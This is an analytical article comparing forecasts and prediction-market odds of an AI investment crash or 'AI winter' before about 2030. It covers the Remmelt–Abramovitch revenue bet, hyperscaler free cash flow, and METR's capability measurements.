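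Annualizing assumes a constant rate, with a crash equally likely in each week that begins without one. This is doubtful close to a deadline. If Nvidia is near its all-time high with a month to go, its share price would have to halve within that month, which almost never happens to large companies, so the true odds should fall faster than a constant rate implies. Annualizing also treats uncertainty about wording as risk that builds up over time. It would turn FutureSearch's 13% into about 31% a year, although another year would hardly raise the chance that an ambiguous clause triggers.

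People can misread a market if they don't adjust for the time left until each deadline. On September 23, Henrikh found that Polymarket put the odds of a crash at 10% by the end of 2026 and 21% by June 30, 2027, and concluded that traders expected a crash, only "not yet". But the second deadline was almost three times as far away. The annualized odds are 32% and 26%, so traders saw slightly more risk per month before New Year than over the longer period. That difference is too small to draw conclusions from. Several of these prices are available only in unofficial copies of the sites, and Henrikh saw trackers list the same market at anywhere from 14% to 34% in a single week.

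### Money without progress, progress without money

Few markets test for a stall in capabilities, and those that do mostly concern a deliberate one. Manifold's *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat* stood at 18% in October 2025, or about 5% a year. It resolves Yes only if polls in the United States and two other rich countries find that most people see AI as a threat to humanity, and humans then deliberately slow AI development significantly before 2030. Both things must happen, despite the conditional title, so 18% is lower than the traders' chance of a deliberate winter once people feel threatened. Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* requires a 12-month plateau. One commenter thought an intentional winter fairly likely at some point, especially in the United States, but could not imagine a global one before 2031.

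A plateau would be an abrupt change from the present. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. If the doubling time lengthened to a year, progress would be much slower, but it would not be a plateau because horizons would still double each year. Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so an apparent plateau might only mean that the tests had run out of hard tasks.

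Funding could disappear without any such stall. A reply to another forum post, *If an AI financial bubble popped*, lists several possible triggers, including export controls on rare earths, trouble at TSMC in Taiwan, slightly disappointing adoption, and a struggling company's decision to give up on language models. None of these would make existing AI systems worse.

Progress would probably continue for a while after such a crash. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. Labs would also keep the chips they already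 had. Google estimates the useful life of its servers at about six years, so machines it bought in 2026 could still be running experiments in 2031.

But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Labs that could no longer buy chips would have to choose between experiments, training and serving customers, and some would close. A deep funding winter would therefore probably slow progress considerably, even if it didn't stop it.

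Spending could also outlast progress. *What happens if we have another AI winter?* cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's are technically feasible by 2030. Going much further would take more than 40% of US electricity. If that is right, physical limits will mostly constrain scaling after 2030, but progress could still stall earlier for other reasons. Companies would then be slow to cut spending because they have signed long contracts. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald.

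Investors can react much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed. Henrikh reports that an index of semiconductor shares then fell 5.9% in one day, although no model had become less capable. If progress stalled in 2029, a question about share prices could resolve Yes within weeks, while one about capital expenditure might still resolve No at the end of the year.

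## Why do some forecasters expect a crash, and how do their odds compare?

Most people who forecast an AI crash argue that companies are spending far more on AI than they will earn back from customers. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Other forecasters expect slow progress but no crash.

### Unreliable systems, limited hardware and thin profits

In early 2023, William Eden predicted an AI winter in a Twitter thread. He thought AI was too unreliable for most valuable work. He argued that most of the money is not in tasks that can tolerate answers that are 99% correct, and that each further step towards perfect reliability is much harder than the last. Self-driving cars, for example, had been expected soon for a decade. He also thought Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, was weakening, and doubted that the world's computing power would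 grow by more than another factor of 100. He expected thin profits too, because analysts had told him that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a web search.

Erich Grunewald answered him that March and put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%. He argued that people judge AI by the hardest things it can do, which it often gets wrong, and stop noticing a task once AI does it well. In an earlier test, GPT-3 had correctly sorted none of 50 lists of ten single-digit numbers with one prompt and two of 50 with another. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five such lists, and it sorted all of them. He thought self-driving cars were a poor comparison, because driving combines many tasks and a failure in any of them can kill someone. Even so, self-driving companies had raised over $12 billion in 2021, years after the early promises had failed.

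On hardware, Grunewald expected better manufacturing, better algorithms and bigger budgets to help even if Moore's law ended. He pointed out that in late 2019 Metaculus forecasters had given a 58% chance that it would end by 2025, which looked far too high by 2023.

Hardware limits have not stopped AI from advancing so far. As Grunewald expected, companies have spent far more on computing power, and algorithms have improved too. Both men were partly wrong about money. Grunewald cited OpenAI's hope of $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Its revenue was $3.7 billion that year and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Garfinkle's *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (2026). But he also expected ChatGPT to be profitable within a year or two, and OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X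 in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Its spending exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion, so the rest of the loss presumably came from accounting charges. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, so customers pay more than it costs to serve them, but not nearly enough to cover the company's other costs.

Some readers objected to Grunewald's definition of a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. One thought the dot-com crash had probably met this definition, although internet use kept growing and hardly anyone would call 2002–2010 an "internet winter". The same reader put the chance of such a fall in AI investment above 30%, but thought an "AI autumn" more likely, in which investment is steady, AI is widely used and advances are slower. Another put the chance of a huge fall in investment far above 30%, because investment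 rises and falls with the economy.

Grunewald agreed that investment could halve without a real winter. He deliberately chose a lenient test to show that a winter was unlikely even by that standard. But a more lenient test makes a 5% probability harder to defend. Over almost seven years, 5% works out to about 0.8% a year, or one halving every 130 years, which seems much too low for a young industry that depends on investors' enthusiasm.

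### Remmelt's changing odds

Remmelt (2024) gave much higher odds in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*. On August 20, 2024, he put the chance of an AI winter within five years at 80% or more. By an AI winter, he meant a large fall in AI investment and a crash in AI companies' shares, both lasting at least three months. He thought the industry could not keep investing over $600 billion a year while the major labs earned little revenue and no profit.

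Remmelt wants to restrict AI companies and hopes that a crash would make this easier, which may affect his judgement. Grunewald also wrote that he would be relieved by a winter, even though he would probably lose his job in AI governance research, but he put the chance of one at only 5%.

A few days later, Remmelt quoted another researcher, Igor Krawczuk, who was 80% certain that existing methods couldn't handle reasoning and planning efficiently. Krawczuk said he would be surprised if investment lasted unless the leading labs achieved both in the coming months. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, less than a month later.

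Remmelt raised his forecast to 90% in October and returned to 80% in November. In February 2025 he cut it to 40%, admitting he had underestimated how quickly technology leaders would gain influence over the new US government. He raised it to 50% two weeks later, after Microsoft cancelled some data center deals, and to 60% on March 8, when he decided he had overreacted in February. On March 17, after two hours of listing the reasons on each side, he settled on a 70% chance by August 2029. He had posted no further change in the thread by September 2026.

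His reasons for expecting a crash in March 2025 included:

- OpenAI had lost about $5 billion the year before.
- Its GPT-4.5 model was only slightly better than its predecessor after 18 months of work.
- Cheap rivals such as DeepSeek were pushing prices down.
- SoftBank, a main backer of OpenAI's Stargate data centers, needed to borrow to pay its share.
- In a recession, people could cancel their subscriptions and switch to free models.

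As reasons a crash might not happen, he listed US government support for AI, competition with China, the chance that the Pentagon would prop up the labs, and the possibility that researchers would find a more efficient design.

Several of his reasons for a crash now look weaker. Prices may have come under pressure, but OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, and Microsoft has kept building data centers. But the labs' dependence on investors has become a bigger concern. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it would take in from 2026 to 2030. If investors refused to cover that gap, OpenAI would have to cut back sharply even if its customers stayed.

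Remmelt's 70% is less extreme than it sounds because it covers almost four and a half years. That is about 24% a year, roughly the same as the lowest annualized odds in the Polymarket and Manifold crash markets. If he still sees the same yearly risk, his estimate of the chance of a crash by August 2029 should have dropped to about 52% by December 2026, because part of the period has passed without one.

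He also never specified how large the "large reduction" in his definition must be, so a lenient judge might have counted even the falls of 2022 as a crash.

### The bet with Marcus Abramovitch

In May 2025 Remmelt found someone to bet against him. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if there was. A crash means that at least two of these three things happen:

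- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

The bet breaks even at a 16.7% chance of a crash. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, most of it from the risk that fraud or internal turmoil would bring down one of the companies. At that estimate, Abramovitch's expected gain was $3,800. Eleven days later, Remmelt cut his estimate to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. He found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving.

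Another forum user had already pointed out that the bet didn't match Remmelt's view. Remmelt thought investors would probably pull out while customers mostly kept paying, but the bet required revenue to fall by at least half. Remmelt replied that the terms were a compromise. He had proposed measuring venture capital deals, but Abramovitch wanted to avoid measures that interest rates or tariffs could affect. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Remmelt worried that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price.

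Abramovitch has effectively won. OpenAI's revenue was eight times the threshold in 2025, and it earned another $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic took in $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Neither company can now meet its condition in either year, and Nvidia meeting its own would not be enough. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, nearly 13 times the threshold. The result is good evidence that Abramovitch was right about demand, but little evidence of whether investors will pull out by 2029.

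### Can spending keep growing?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects "a bit of an AI winter", or at least slower progress, only if AI has not transformed the economy by 2030. In a debate in about 2025, he estimated that the largest training run of 2020 had cost $3–5 million and that the cost had since risen about 300-fold. Another rise of that size would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, which he thought technology companies could not afford.

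The cost in his example roughly triples every year, so doubling the largest affordable budget would delay the limit by only about seven months. But if algorithms keep improving quickly, progress may not need training budgets to grow that fast. Kokotajlo's slowdown would also start around 2030, so he could be right even if there is no winter before then. Spending could also level off at an enormous sum without falling.

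Epoch AI examined whether the hyperscalers could keep paying for their data centers out of their own income. Using company filings from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it fitted exponential trends to their quarterly capital expenditure and operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in before it invests) from spring 2023 to early 2026. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. The trends cross around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters if the fit starts at a different date. After that, the companies' combined operating cash flow would no longer cover their capital expenditure, leaving them with negative free cash flow.

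The crossing came at about the time the trends implied. In the third quarter, free cash flow was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results. Together, the four were about $26 billion short. Epoch AI's trends implied that Alphabet would not go negative until early 2027, or Meta until later that year. One quarter can mislead, though. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of its own chips, and Amazon usually collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies still had $62.4 billion of free cash flow over the past year, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

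If both trends continued for two more years, cash from operations would cover only about half of capital expenditure. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations*, expects the gap to force choices that hurt shareholders. The companies have several ways to fill it. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, explains that Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities, could borrow, and is creating a new class of shares that it could sell. Meta can also spread the cost by leasing data centers it partly owns. 王 reports that S&P expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

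Investors are already nervous. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it reported results, and Alphabet's fell 12.6% after its report, their largest one-day drop since the company went public. If investors stopped funding the gap, the hyperscalers would have to slow their spending, but it could still grow 23% a year, in line with operating cash flow, so a winter would not necessarily follow. For spending to halve, the companies would also have to decide that the data centers weren't worth building, or lose much of their income from other businesses.

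Cloud companies currently have good reasons to keep building data centers. Cloud revenue in the third quarter was 39% higher than a year earlier at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Microsoft's customers have also signed contracts for $677 billion of future business. But some of the demand for data centers comes from AI labs whose own income is uncertain. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic has signed $630 billion of computing contracts with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. It can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that, which is more than nine years of its revenue at the second-quarter rate.

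Anthropic is in better financial shape than Eden's argument about thin profits suggests. In late 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was earning about $2.08. Its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion in the first half of the year, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. But if its revenue stops growing before the largest bills arrive, it would need new investors to pay them. Without those investors, its suppliers would lose some of the income they are counting on, and a problem at one lab could spread to the companies building data centers.

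### Slow progress without a crash

Remmelt and Abramovitch both thought AI would develop more gradually than *AI 2027* described, but only Remmelt expected a crash.

The best-known argument for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Even if AI methods improve quickly, companies need time to build useful products and reorganise their work around them, and people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Slow adoption would cause a crash only if investors had counted on much faster adoption and lost patience.

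The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about slow progress in its 2025 survey of AI experts. In the "slow" scenario for the end of 2030, AI can write literature reviews like a capable PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. The "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios describe more progress.

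The institute first reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance. But it had asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match. An expert who was certain that 28% would choose the slow scenario would give the same answer as one who thought this only slightly more likely than not. The 28% is therefore neither a probability nor the share of experts who chose the scenario themselves. The institute corrected the report's wording after critics pointed this out.

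One critic also complained that even the slow scenario was close to AGI and that experts had no option for anything slower. A co-author of the report replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so "slow" included any lesser progress. Some people had complained instead that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

In software, AI has probably passed it now, since the time horizons METR measures are well beyond eight hours. Household robots may take longer, and Metaculus forecasters did not expect comparable ones until mid-2032. But even a perfect version of the question would be of little use for predicting a crash, because the panel could choose "slow" after either steady but modest progress or a collapse in funding.

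### The odds side by side

Only two pairs of forecasts in the table use the same test. In both pairs, the higher odds are at least six times the lower, so the forecasters disagree about more than definitions. Remmelt's yearly odds of a crash are about 30 times Grunewald's odds of a fall in investment, but some of that gap could come from Remmelt's looser idea of a large fall.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Odds | Annualized | Same test as |
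|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald, March 2023 | Yearly global AI investment falls by at least half | 2030 | 5% | 0.8% | Commenter |
| Commenter on Grunewald's post | Same | 2030 | over 30% | over 5% | Grunewald |
| Remmelt, March 2025 | Large fall in investment and a share crash, both lasting three months | August 2029 | 70% | 24% | None |
| Remmelt's first estimate for the bet, May 2025 | Two of three revenue conditions | End of 2026 | 25% | 16% | Abramovitch |
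| Abramovitch, May 2025 | Same | End of 2026 | 4% | 2% | Remmelt's bet |
| Kokotajlo, about 2025 | Progress slows if AI has not transformed the economy | Around 2030 | None given | – | None |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Panelists choose "slow progress" as the best match | End of 2030 | 28% of panelists | – | None |
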